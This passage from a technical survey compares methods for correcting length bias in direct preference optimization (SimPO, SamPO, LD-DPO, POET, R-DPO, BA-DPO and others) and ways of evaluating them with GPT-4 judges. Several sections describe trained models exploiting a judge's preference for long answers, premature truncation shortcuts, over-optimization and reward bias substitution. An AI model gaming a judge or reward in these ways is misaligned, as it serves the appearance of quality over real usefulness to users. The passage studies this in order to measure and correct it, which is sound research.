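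SimPO achieved a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' main settings, but its answers were longer than DPO's in three of them, by up to 26%. They argue that SimPO exploits length very little, on the grounds that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its ordinary one. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, however, they report a win rate of 32.1% with the length control and 34.8% without it. Liu and colleagues found that SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's for all six models they trained, so whether SimPO gives longer or shorter answers than DPO depends on the set-up.

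SimPO can also shorten answers far too much. When Lu and colleagues used it to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on the Anthropic conversations, the answers averaged 14.77 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, where the limit was 256. Where the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links, SimPO's whole answer was "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, which Lu and colleagues suspect was partly because it had to choose one of the two. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO averaged 32 tokens and won 33% of comparisons, and some of its summaries were ungrammatical.

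*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for such short answers. In a long, coherent text, later tokens tend to be easier to predict than early ones, so the average log-probability per token rises with length. The paper shows this trend for two base models on UltraFeedback. A loss that lowers this average for rejected answers can therefore reward the model for ending them early, whatever is wrong with their content. Gupta and colleagues call this premature truncation a shortcut that length normalisation creates.

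The rejected answers in a fixed dataset keep their length, but training can lower their scores by raising the probability of the end token partway through them, which makes the recorded next token less likely. The model may then stop early in its own answers too. SimPO's weighting could also favour brevity. Longer answers begin with higher average scores, so a short chosen answer often starts with a lower average score than a long rejected one, which gives the pair a larger weight. Each token of a 10-token answer also counts ten times as much as each token of a 100-token answer. Neither explanation accounts for the settings in which SimPO lengthened answers, and Lu and colleagues' experiment does not show which mechanism produced the 15-token average.

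Gupta and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty on stopping early:

penalty = λ · Σ_y P(end token at position |y|) · max(0, target − |y|)

The sum runs over the answers to a prompt, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the target length is that of the longest answer. The penalty is large when the model is likely to end a short answer where it ended in the data. It applies to both chosen and rejected answers, so it discourages the model from ending a short answer even when that answer was the better one.

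With this penalty and a loss that uses several answers per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 60.3% on AlpacaEval 2, or 52.2% when controlled for length. The 8-point difference suggests that long answers contributed to the wins.

### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO keeps the sums but makes them equally long. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, it picks 100 of the chosen answer's tokens at random and adds up only their log ratios. The margin becomes

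Δ = β · Σ_{t in S_w} log(π/π_ref) − β · Σ_{t in S_l} log(π/π_ref)

where S_w and S_l are random samples of min(T_w, T_l) tokens from the two answers. The policy still computes every token's probability from the full text before it.

On average, this margin equals the difference between the two per-token averages, multiplied by the length of the shorter answer. SamPO is therefore closely related to length-normalised DPO, with a different scale and some random noise. Lu and colleagues prefer SamPO because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens. Their results support that choice but do not explain why SamPO does better. On Tülu 2, SamPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6%, compared with 14.5% for averaging, but its answers were longer (339 tokens against 283). Always selecting the top-ranked tokens instead of a random sample gave a win rate of 14.3%.

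SamPO shortened answers in several tests. Lu and colleagues measured 375 tokens for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 422 after standard DPO, and 113 for Pythia on the Anthropic conversations, compared with 250. Liu and colleagues found reductions for all six of their models, ranging from under 1% to 15%.

On the Reddit summaries, however, Lu and colleagues reported that SamPO wrote more than DPO, averaging 69.5 tokens compared with 53.8. It also beat the starting model more often, in 66% of comparisons rather than 61%, so some of the extra text may have been useful. SamPO also lengthened answers in a 2026 retest. When Lu and colleagues repeatedly replaced the reference model with the latest policy during SamPO training, the Reddit summaries averaged 49.5 tokens and won 74% of comparisons.

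Lowering β usually makes responses longer under DPO, but under SamPO it made them shorter. After one pass through UltraFeedback with SamPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 424 tokens at β = 0.5, 420 at β = 0.1 and 317 at β = 0.01. This suggests that once the two sums have equal numbers of terms, the remaining signal in those pairs favours shorter responses for this model.

Lu and colleagues also tried SamPO on a much larger model, based on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 and trained on about 480,000 preference pairs. Human annotators judged whether its answers to difficult prompts were acceptable. The acceptance rate, averaged over reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role play, was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. This is evidence about quality at a larger scale, but they did not report how long the answers were.

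### Discounting the excess tokens

Random sampling gives every part of the longer answer the same chance of counting. LD-DPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, instead gives full weight to its opening and less to the tokens that extend past the end of the shorter answer. If ℓ is the length of the shorter answer, LD-DPO replaces an answer's log-probability with

Σ_{t≤ℓ} log π(y_t|x, y_<t) + α · Σ_{t>ℓ} log π(y_t|x, y_<t)

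At α = 1 this is standard DPO, and at α = 0 the excess tokens have no effect. A value in between reduces their influence but keeps some of their information. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" models had only the researchers' own supervised fine-tuning, while the others were already instruction-tuned.

| Model | Before training | DPO | LD-DPO | DPO win rate | LD-DPO win rate |
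|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 208 | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 449 | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 144 | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 308 | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 155 | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 356 | 35.6% | 40.9% |

LD-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in every case, and slightly shorter than the starting model's. The win rates somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α and used the results to find the best one for each model. The best values were 0.3 for Llama 2 chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 instruct. They interpret this as evidence that more capable models are less sensitive to length. Three models are too few to establish that, especially since they also differ in size and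 earlier training.

For Llama 3 instruct, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 produced most of the reduction in length. Lowering it further shortened answers only a little more and reduced the win rate. The excess tokens therefore contain something worth learning, as one would expect if longer answers sometimes win because they are more informative.

Another test on this model helps show how unequal sums lengthen answers. When Liu and colleagues applied the discount only to chosen answers, which affects only pairs where the chosen answer is longer, average length fell by 41 tokens. It fell by 42 tokens when they applied the discount only to rejected answers, and by 85 when they applied it to both.

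Discounting the excess tokens in long rejected answers made the model's answers shorter, which is surprising because lowering those tokens' probabilities should teach the model to write less. The last row of the table on log ratios suggests an explanation. A long rejected answer has many tokens whose probabilities can fall, so the pair's margin grows quickly and its weight shrinks before the model has learned much from the short chosen answer. Discounting the excess slows this down, which gives the short answer more influence. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the bias comes from the sum and does not require labellers to prefer long answers.

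It also conflicts with part of Liu and colleagues' explanation. They say verbosity comes mainly from the tendency to favour long chosen answers, but in their test long rejected answers mattered just as much.

### Cutting both answers to the same length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler method, POET, in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. POET cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then applies the ordinary DPO or SimPO loss. This resembles LD-DPO with α = 0, but its purpose is to focus training on the opening of an answer, where a mistake can affect everything that follows.

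They prove that, for DPO, comparing openings of equal length can lead to the same optimal policy as comparing full answers. The proof uses the token-by-token view of DPO. Under the optimal policy, the scores of the first k tokens add up to

rewards for the first k tokens + V(text so far) − V(prompt)

where V is the value defined earlier, the expected future reward after the KL penalty. The prompt's value is the same for both answers, so the difference between their scores at token k is the difference in rewards so far plus expected future value. If labellers compared openings on that basis, the DPO loss would have the same optimum as before.

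But real labels compare finished answers, so POET assumes that the better answer also has the better opening. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete the shortened answers, then used a reward model to compare each completion with the shorter answer in its pair. The original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data. In a separate comparison of three training sets using SimPO, POET raised the length-controlled win rate where at least 98.5% of rankings held and lowered it by 2.8 points where only 93.8% did.

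The table shows their main results with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Lengths are in characters.

| Starting model | Length before training | Length with DPO | Length with POET | DPO win rate, length-controlled | POET win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 931 | 1,569 | 1,401 | 12.9% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 976 | 1,644 | 1,403 | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 1,932 | 1,998 | 1,615 | 65.9% | 70.4% |
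| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 1,558 | 2,026 | 1,756 | 78.4% | 79.7% |

POET shortened DPO's answers in all four settings, but three of the four models still wrote longer answers than before training. For the two instruction-tuned models, the ordinary win rate fell by 4 to 5 points while the length-controlled rate rose. With SimPO, POET instead lengthened the two base models' answers, from 1,777 to 1,939 and 1,964 characters.

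Cutting the longer answer does not remove all information about length. The shorter answer is still complete, so if its end token counts as part of the answer, the loss still trains the model on where that answer stopped. When the shorter answer is the rejected one, training makes stopping there less likely. A dataset in which longer answers are usually preferred can therefore still teach the model to keep writing.

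POET is best suited to tasks where the difference between answers appears early, such as safety, since a refusal usually begins in the first few words. When Xiao and colleagues trained the base Mistral model on pairs in which the safer answer was preferred, it responded safely to 45.2% of harmful requests with DPO and 82.1% with POET. They warn that the method may not suit mathematics, where the final answer comes at the end.

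Xiao and colleagues also tested the effect of unequal lengths separately from that of end tokens. They trained the base Mistral model on only the first quarter of each answer, which removed both endings but left the two answers in a pair with different lengths. The length-controlled win rate was 14.1%. When they first cut both answers to the same length and then kept a quarter of that, it was 23.5%. Unequal lengths therefore seem to make DPO less effective even when the loss contains no end tokens. They used UltraFeedback data, so the test does not show what would happen with unbiased labels, and they did not report the lengths of these models' answers.

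Another comparison with the same model weakens the case that the sum itself produces long answers. D²PO, a variant of DPO, multiplies each token's term by a factor that shrinks by 2% with every position. These factors add up to about 49 for a 200-token answer and 50 for a 400-token one, so doubling the length adds almost nothing to the total weight. Yet the model's answers averaged 1,925 characters with D²PO, 1,569 with standard DPO and 1,319 with SamPO. D²PO also gives very little weight to the end of a long answer, which could have lengthened answers for a different reason.

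## Correcting for length with an extra term in the loss

Averaging, sampling or cutting tokens changes how length enters the DPO loss, but it doesn't specify how much extra length should be worth. Park and colleagues' R-DPO sets this value with a fixed penalty per token. Later methods learn a correction from the preference labels or treat length as part of the user's request.

### A price per token

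R-DPO starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts α for every token of the answer:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here r is still the reward behind the labellers' choices. The derivation of DPO goes through with r − α|y| in place of r, so the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|) / β) / Z(x)

Solving for r moves the penalty to the other side of the equation and changes its sign:

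r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β · log Z(x)

The labellers' reward is therefore the implicit reward plus α per token, apart from the term in Z(x), which cancels within a pair as before. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

The labels are fixed, and the new term accounts for part of the labellers' preference for the longer answer, so the policy has to account only for the rest. The term is therefore not a bonus for long answers, despite its plus sign.

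In the earlier example with answers of 50 or 100 tokens, the long answer's reward was 0.2 higher, and standard DPO's optimal policy produced it 88% of the time at β = 0.1. A penalty of 0.004 per token cancels this difference, so the long answer's share stays at the reference model's 50%. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the long answer's net reward is 0.3 lower than the short one's, and the share falls to 5%.

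The extra term also changes how strongly each pair affects training. If α is 0.01, the chosen answer has 180 tokens and the rejected one has 80, the length term is +1. If the shorter answer were the chosen one, the term would be −1.

| Lead of the chosen answer in implicit reward | Weight in DPO | Weight in R-DPO, chosen answer longer | Weight in R-DPO, chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
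| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Park and colleagues compare the extra term to a separate learning rate for each pair. The policy learns less from a pair when the preferred answer is the longer one, and more when it is the shorter one.

### Win rates at the same length

R-DPO's clearest gains appear between models whose answers have about the same average length. With the penalty, Pythia models trained at β = 0.05 or 0.1 wrote answers about as long as standard DPO's at β = 0.5, but did better against the dataset's preferred answers. The improvement in win rate, judged by GPT-4, was close to 20% on the Anthropic conversations and close to 15% on the Reddit summaries. (The paper gives the second β as 0.01, which is not among the settings it lists, so 0.1 is probably what it means.)

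These comparisons change β as well as the penalty. A high β limits length by keeping the policy close to the reference model in every respect, while a length penalty leaves the policy free to change its content. Consistent with this, the penalised models had a higher KL divergence from the reference model than the β = 0.5 models with the same answer length.

At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on the conversations and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 answers per model, the 90% confidence interval is about ±5 percentage points, so the test could miss a small loss of quality. But GPT-4 prefers longer answers, which makes a steady win rate for much shorter ones more impressive.

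Park and colleagues also added the length penalty to the two-epoch run on the conversations, where it made a larger difference. Standard DPO had almost doubled its answer length and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch. With α at 0.1, length hardly rose at first and the win rate improved throughout. By the end, the penalised model had a higher win rate than standard DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

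Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO learns to write more, which raises its score from the judge, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. The length penalty removes that easy gain. Another possible explanation is that the penalised policy changed more slowly and had not yet reached the point where over-optimization sets in. Rafailov and colleagues later found that a length penalty did not prevent over-optimization, which fits this second explanation.

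### How large the penalty should be

Park and colleagues use different values of α in different experiments:

| Experiment | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of answer lengths | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Win rates | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Two-epoch run | 0.1 | None |
| Plots of implicit reward in the appendix | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Sample answers | 0.05 | 0.05 |

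The 0.2 and 0.5 may be misprints for 0.02 and 0.05. Two summaries in this dataset typically differ by about 16 tokens, so at α = 0.5 the length term would be 8, and a typical pair whose chosen summary is longer would start with a weight of 0.0003.

Even the smaller values look too large in theory. A penalty of 0.01 per token is 14 times the reward per token, about 0.0007, that would explain the length gap in the conversations. With that penalty, β = 0.1 and exponentially distributed lengths, the optimal policy's answers would average about 9 tokens. But in the experiment, the penalised models still wrote slightly longer answers than the fine-tuned model they started from. Either training stopped far from the optimum, or the policy's implicit reward rose with length more than the labels justify. The second possibility fits Park and colleagues' finding of the same rise on the models' own answers,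 even with a penalty.

The effect of a given α also varies between set-ups. Phi-2, trained on UltraFeedback with α = 0.05, averaged 269 tokens, compared with 276 for standard DPO, and scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (6.50 against 6.48). Its first-turn answers were 3 tokens longer than standard DPO's. But on MultiPref, a penalty of 0.02 cut a small Qwen model's answers to less than half their original length, as described below.

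*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same term in repeated rounds of DPO, each with the latest policy as its reference model. In a similar iterative set-up, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that R-DPO and a length penalty on the reward both shortened answers only to a limited degree. This may be because resetting the reference model lets any remaining reward for length accumulate from round to round.

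Developers can avoid training a model for every candidate α by applying the penalty when they label the data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* does this, using random search to find the penalty that minimizes the average absolute difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. Each trial takes little computation because it only relabels existing answers. Like other ways of balancing lengths, however, this method can discard a justified preference for detail.

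### Learning the bias instead of fixing it

BA-DPO, short for Bias-Adjusted DPO, replaces the fixed price with a number that training estimates. Ferrara and colleagues put the labeller bias θ_k from their model of the votes into the loss:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + θ_k · (δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)))

where δ is again 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together. With every θ_k at zero, this is standard DPO. Once θ_k is positive, a win by the long answer counts for less and a win by the short one counts for more, as in R-DPO.

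On MultiPref, an answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in its pair. Pairs with more similar lengths get no correction, so the policy can learn about quality from them. If the longer answer always counted as long, 99.5% of the comparisons would pair a long answer with a short one, leaving almost no uncorrected pairs.

This correction fits the votes in MultiPref better than a per-token penalty like R-DPO's, which grows with every extra token. The longer answer's advantage in those votes hardly changed with the length ratio.

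The simplest version of BA-DPO learns a single θ for all labellers. Another learns a shared average plus a deviation for each labeller. A third version, with a completely separate θ for each of MultiPref's 227 labellers, removed only 17% of the length that DPO added. Assigning the votes to random labellers removed almost as much, 16%, so knowing who had voted did not help. Each separate θ learns from only one person's votes, so it changes too slowly.

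### Choosing the anchor

BA-DPO needs an anchor that sets how much the final policy should favour longer responses, because votes alone can't show how much of a shared preference for length is bias and how much reflects real value. The default anchor is the reference model. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model and θ at zero, then fits the shared preference mostly through θ rather than the policy.

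The loss doesn't guarantee this outcome, which happens because θ learns much faster than the policy, with a learning rate of 0.01 compared with 0.0000005 for the fully fine-tuned model. In Ferrara and colleagues' calibration runs, simulated labellers with a known bias towards names associated with women and with Black people voted on answers signed with names. BA-DPO removed 93% and 84% of the shifts that DPO caused, but only 72% and 55% when the policy's learning rate was four times as high. The estimated bias towards women's names was almost unchanged, but the policy had learned part of the bias before θ could.

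The starting value of θ matters less. On MultiPref, the single θ settled at 0.84 when it started at 0.99 and at 0.77 to 0.81 when it started at zero.

The alternative anchor is a target rate. If the reference model shows the attribute at rate p and developers want rate t, the required shift in reward is

c = β · (log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p)))

The same formula works for a policy that is already biased. One DPO model signed with a woman's name 96.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, a shift of −0.34 would bring that rate to 50%. Ferrara and colleagues used such shifts to retrain a smaller DPO model on its own answers, without any new votes. The first attempt fell short, but after calibration the rate averaged 50% over three runs. Length has no obvious fair rate as names do, so the experiments on length use the reference model as the anchor.

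### Results on MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using α = 0.005 for R-DPO. The table gives average answer length and the share of DPO's added length that each method removed. The accuracy gap is the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs with one long and one short answer, minus its accuracy on the other pairs.

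| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Removed | Accuracy gap | Tokens, 8B | Removed | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | | | 310 | | |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 0.13 | 378 | 0% | 0.10 |
| BA-DPO, single bias | 341 | 45% | 0.02 | 344 | 50% | 0.03 |
| BA-DPO, average and deviations | 335 | 51% | 0.00 | 347 | 46% | 0.05 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.04 | 317 | 89% | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.09 | 383 | −7% | 0.06 |

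DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68, and BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. BA-DPO also removed about half of the 82 tokens that DPO added to the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, though that estimate varied widely between runs. SamPO made answers longer than DPO did, by 36 tokens on the smaller model and 5 on the larger one, but the 5-token difference is within the variation between runs.

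R-DPO shortened answers more than BA-DPO did, but its accuracy gap became negative. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that it reversed the bias, making the policy favour the shorter answer. In related runs on the smaller model, R-DPO's implicit reward matched 46.9% of votes on pairs with one long and one short answer. Always picking the shorter answer would match about 27%, so the reversal was mild.

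The same runs weaken the case for BA-DPO somewhat. On pairs of similar length, the implicit rewards of DPO, BA-DPO and R-DPO all agreed with only about 52% of votes. BA-DPO scored about 53% on the other pairs. The gap between its two scores is close to zero because both are barely better than chance. This shows that its reward no longer relies on length, but not that it now tracks quality.

BA-DPO's answers are still 34 to 53 tokens longer than the reference model's, and no one knows how much of that extra length is useful. The reward model's scores cannot settle this, because for the 8-billion-parameter model they ranked the methods almost exactly from longest answers to shortest, with SamPO first and the reference model last.

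Ferrara and colleagues also tried R-DPO at α = 0.02, which they call its published strength. The answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's 295 in those runs, and the reward model scored them below the reference model's. Setting α to 0.02 amounts to assuming that, when two answers differ by 200 tokens, labellers give the longer one 4 points more reward. The actual advantage in MultiPref is about 1 point, so the policy has to favour the shorter answer by 3 points to fit the votes.

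These short answers also contained Markdown more often, at 70% after adjusting for length, compared with 62% for DPO in the same runs. Ferrara and colleagues see this as bias substitution, in which correcting one bias shifts the optimization towards another. However, the result comes from a single collapsed run. At α = 0.005, R-DPO's share of answers with Markdown was within DPO's margin of error.

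BA-DPO can correct for Markdown instead of length if developers declare Markdown as the attribute. Doing so reduced the accuracy gap for formatting from 0.07 to almost zero on the smaller model and halved it on the larger one.

### Length as an instruction

Some users ask for long answers, so length is not always a fault. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to methods that treat length only as something to suppress. Their approach, presented at ICLR 2026, teaches the model to connect an answer's length with what the prompt asks for.

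The first test measured how much ordinary reward models rely on the prompt. Six reward models ranked 56–64% of held-out pairs correctly. When every prompt was replaced with the text "empty prompt", they ranked 58–65% correctly, and with a random prompt from another pair, 56–64%. Replacing the prompt left the model's preferred answer unchanged in at least 85% of cases. The longer answer wins about 60% of the time in this dataset, so always choosing it would do about as well as the models. The models could also have relied on other features that don't depend on the prompt, such as fluency, but their scores rose strongly with length.

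The response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model reverses the usual comparison. It keeps one answer y fixed and compares two prompts:

P(prompt x₁ fits y better than prompt x₂) = σ(r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y))

Cai and colleagues build these comparisons from ordinary preference pairs by adding a length requirement to the prompt. For instance, a 150-word chosen answer fits the original prompt better than the same prompt with a 100-word limit. An 80-word rejected answer fits the limited prompt better than the original, because it at least meets the limit. A program can count the words, so no other language model has to write or judge anything.

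A simple length bonus cannot help with these comparisons because both sides contain the same answer, so the bonus cancels and the predicted probability stays at 50%. The model has to learn how the length requirement relates to the answer. However, training also uses the original pairs, where a length bonus still lowers the loss. The method therefore teaches the model to use information about length better, but it doesn't directly remove the bias.

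Rc-DPO applies the idea to DPO, but the two prompts differ, so β log Z(x₁) and β log Z(x₂) do not cancel as the two log Z terms do in ordinary DPO. A loss that leaves out their difference may still work in practice, but the original proof no longer guarantees that it has the same optimum as RLHF.

Cai and colleagues report that Rc-DPO had the best win ratios for quality among the methods they compared and produced shorter answers than the others. They describe the improvements as consistent across several models and datasets. They also found that with standard training on length instructions, models quickly learned to follow the instructions, but the content of their answers got worse. Most everyday prompts contain no length requirement, so Rc-DPO's benefit on them depends on the model carrying over what it learned from prompts that do.

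### A length penalty with protection against wrong labels

Length bias can occur alongside careless labels and over-optimization. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, address all three with a method called DPO-COV. For one pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(m + ξ) + λξ − βη · log π(y_w|x)

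where m = r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + ω(|y_w| − |y_l|)

The term with ω is the same length penalty as in R-DPO. The last term keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer, which discourages the policy from moving towards answers outside the data.

The number ξ allows for the possibility that the label is wrong. If λ is below 1, its best value for a given policy is

ξ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − m)

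At λ = 0.7, ξ is zero until m falls below about −0.85. Below that, ξ equals the shortfall, so the pair's weight in training stays at 0.7. In R-DPO, a pair with m = −3 would have a weight of 0.95. The correction therefore limits the influence of pairs that strongly contradict the policy, whether their labels are wrong or are correct but not yet learned.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixed dataset of about 7,000 pairs, with β at 0.05, and measured the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4:

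| Method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| DPO with only the term for chosen answers | 5.50% |
| DPO with only the correction for wrong labels | 7.04% |
| R-DPO | 7.30% |
| DPO-COV | 7.61% |

The length penalty alone achieved about three quarters of DPO-COV's improvement over DPO. The remaining 0.31 points are too few to establish that the combination is better, especially without error bars. The penalty was also weak, at 0.0005 per token. Its effect at the optimum depends on its ratio to β, which is 0.01 here and 0.05 for R-DPO on MultiPref.

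Chen and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best one as the number of pairs grows, provided that the data cover the relevant answers and wrong labels are limited. They define the best policy by an objective that already subtracts ω per token, so the theorem assumes that developers have chosen the right length penalty and does not show how to choose it.

### What developers have to supply

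Each method needs a different decision about length before training starts:

| Method | What developers choose in advance |
|---|---|
| R-DPO | The price per token, α |
| Penalty applied when labelling | The aim of equal lengths, from which a search finds α |
| BA-DPO | What counts as a long answer, the anchor, and how fast the bias parameter learns |
| Rc-DPO | The length requirements to add to prompts |
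| DPO-COV | The price per token ω, the cap λ on each pair's weight, and the strength η of the term for chosen answers |

BA-DPO needs labellers' identities only if it estimates a separate bias for each labeller, and a single bias for all of them worked about as well on length. BA-DPO estimates θ, but choosing length as the attribute already treats most of the shared preference for long answers as bias. Rc-DPO is the only one of the five methods that doesn't require a decision about how much of that preference to remove, because it leaves the original labels and their bias in place.

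Tuning the penalty on held-out preference pairs, as Chen and colleagues did, does not replace this decision. The same labellers usually produce both the training and held-out labels, so a penalty that removed the length bias completely could make the model worse at predicting the held-out labels.

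## How to tell whether a length correction worked

As described earlier, GPT-4 preferred SimPO's 15-token answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, even though they were often too short to be useful. Papers usually report shorter output and a high win rate as success, and this run had both. Any strong enough penalty will shorten the output, and a win rate depends on a judge that may favour a certain length or overlook a loss of accuracy.

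### How much the judge matters

Rafailov and colleagues used two GPT-4 prompts to evaluate the original DPO models on Reddit summaries. In the plain prompt, they asked which summary better covered the important information in the post. In the second, they also asked which was more concise, because under the plain prompt GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The table gives win rates against PPO's summaries at temperature 0.

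| Method | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for concision | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

DPO lost to PPO under one prompt and beat it under the other, although the summaries were the same. The figure from human raters is based on 272 responses, so its margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With that margin, it supports the result from the second prompt.

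However, the second prompt did not improve GPT-4's individual judgments of DPO's summaries. Those judgments matched the human ones 67% of the time, compared with 70% for the plain prompt. (People agreed with one another 65% of the time.) A win rate can be right even when many of the individual judgments are wrong, if the errors in each direction cancel out, but they may not cancel for another pair of models. Prompting for concision also favors any method that shortens answers, so it is a poor test of a length correction on its own.

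The newer judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested still disagreed with people about length. Those models are more than a year old, and most of the studies that Lamparth and colleagues cite on length bias in judges date from 2023 and 2024. The size of the bias in late-2026 judges is uncertain, so developers need to measure it for the judge they use.

Giving the judge a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains, can introduce its own length bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and training against the rubric made answers longer. Judges without the rubric then rated the trained model above the original only for completeness, and below it for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was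 a single training run, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere.

### How length-controlled win rates work

Many of the results in earlier sections are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the opponent and as the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the opponent's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

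P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ_x)

Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the opponent, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The number φ measures how much length affects the model's results. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, and how strongly that difficulty affects this model, ψ. Setting d to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting predictions over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

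Suppose a model would win 40% of comparisons at equal length, φ is 1, and every instruction is equally difficult. Its win rate rises to 59% if its answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and to 64% if they are two standard deviations longer. Further length adds little because the tanh function levels off. The length-controlled win rate is 40% whatever the actual lengths.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for this improvement was 0.07.

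The length-adjusted win rate is clearly better than the raw one, but it cannot separate a bias towards length from a justified preference for detail. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 8 points below its standard ones after adjustment. That gap may reflect missing information, leftover length bias or both.

The regression can also miss padding that hardly varies between instructions. It estimates φ from how a model's results change as its answers become longer or shorter relative to the opponent's. If every answer is longer by about the same amount, the length term is almost constant, and the regression cannot separate it from θ. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on φ, which leads the regression to assign the effect of such padding to θ, so the model would get credit for it. They added the penalty to stop developers from raising a model's score by cutting off the answers it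 does badly on. Without the penalty, the regression would attribute those losses to the short length instead of to the model.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raises the more basic objection that many requests have no single right length. A good answer to a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could be a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a result from this paper in which changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. A correction that changes only length could therefore appear to raise or lower quality by several points.

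*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes adding a word limit to each AlpacaEval instruction instead. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and the tested model's answer is compared with that one. An answer over the limit loses automatically. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time and won only 29% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it 10% of the time and won 39%. The limit caps how much a model can gain from a judge's length bias, but the judge may still prefer longer answers within the limit.

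### Testing a reward on fixed data

Some researchers test the corrected reward instead of a policy trained with it. They check that the reward no longer rises with length on a fixed set of answers and that it still ranks better answers higher. But training changes which answers the policy writes, and the reward may still depend on length on the new answers. The policy may also switch to exploiting another bias, a change that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

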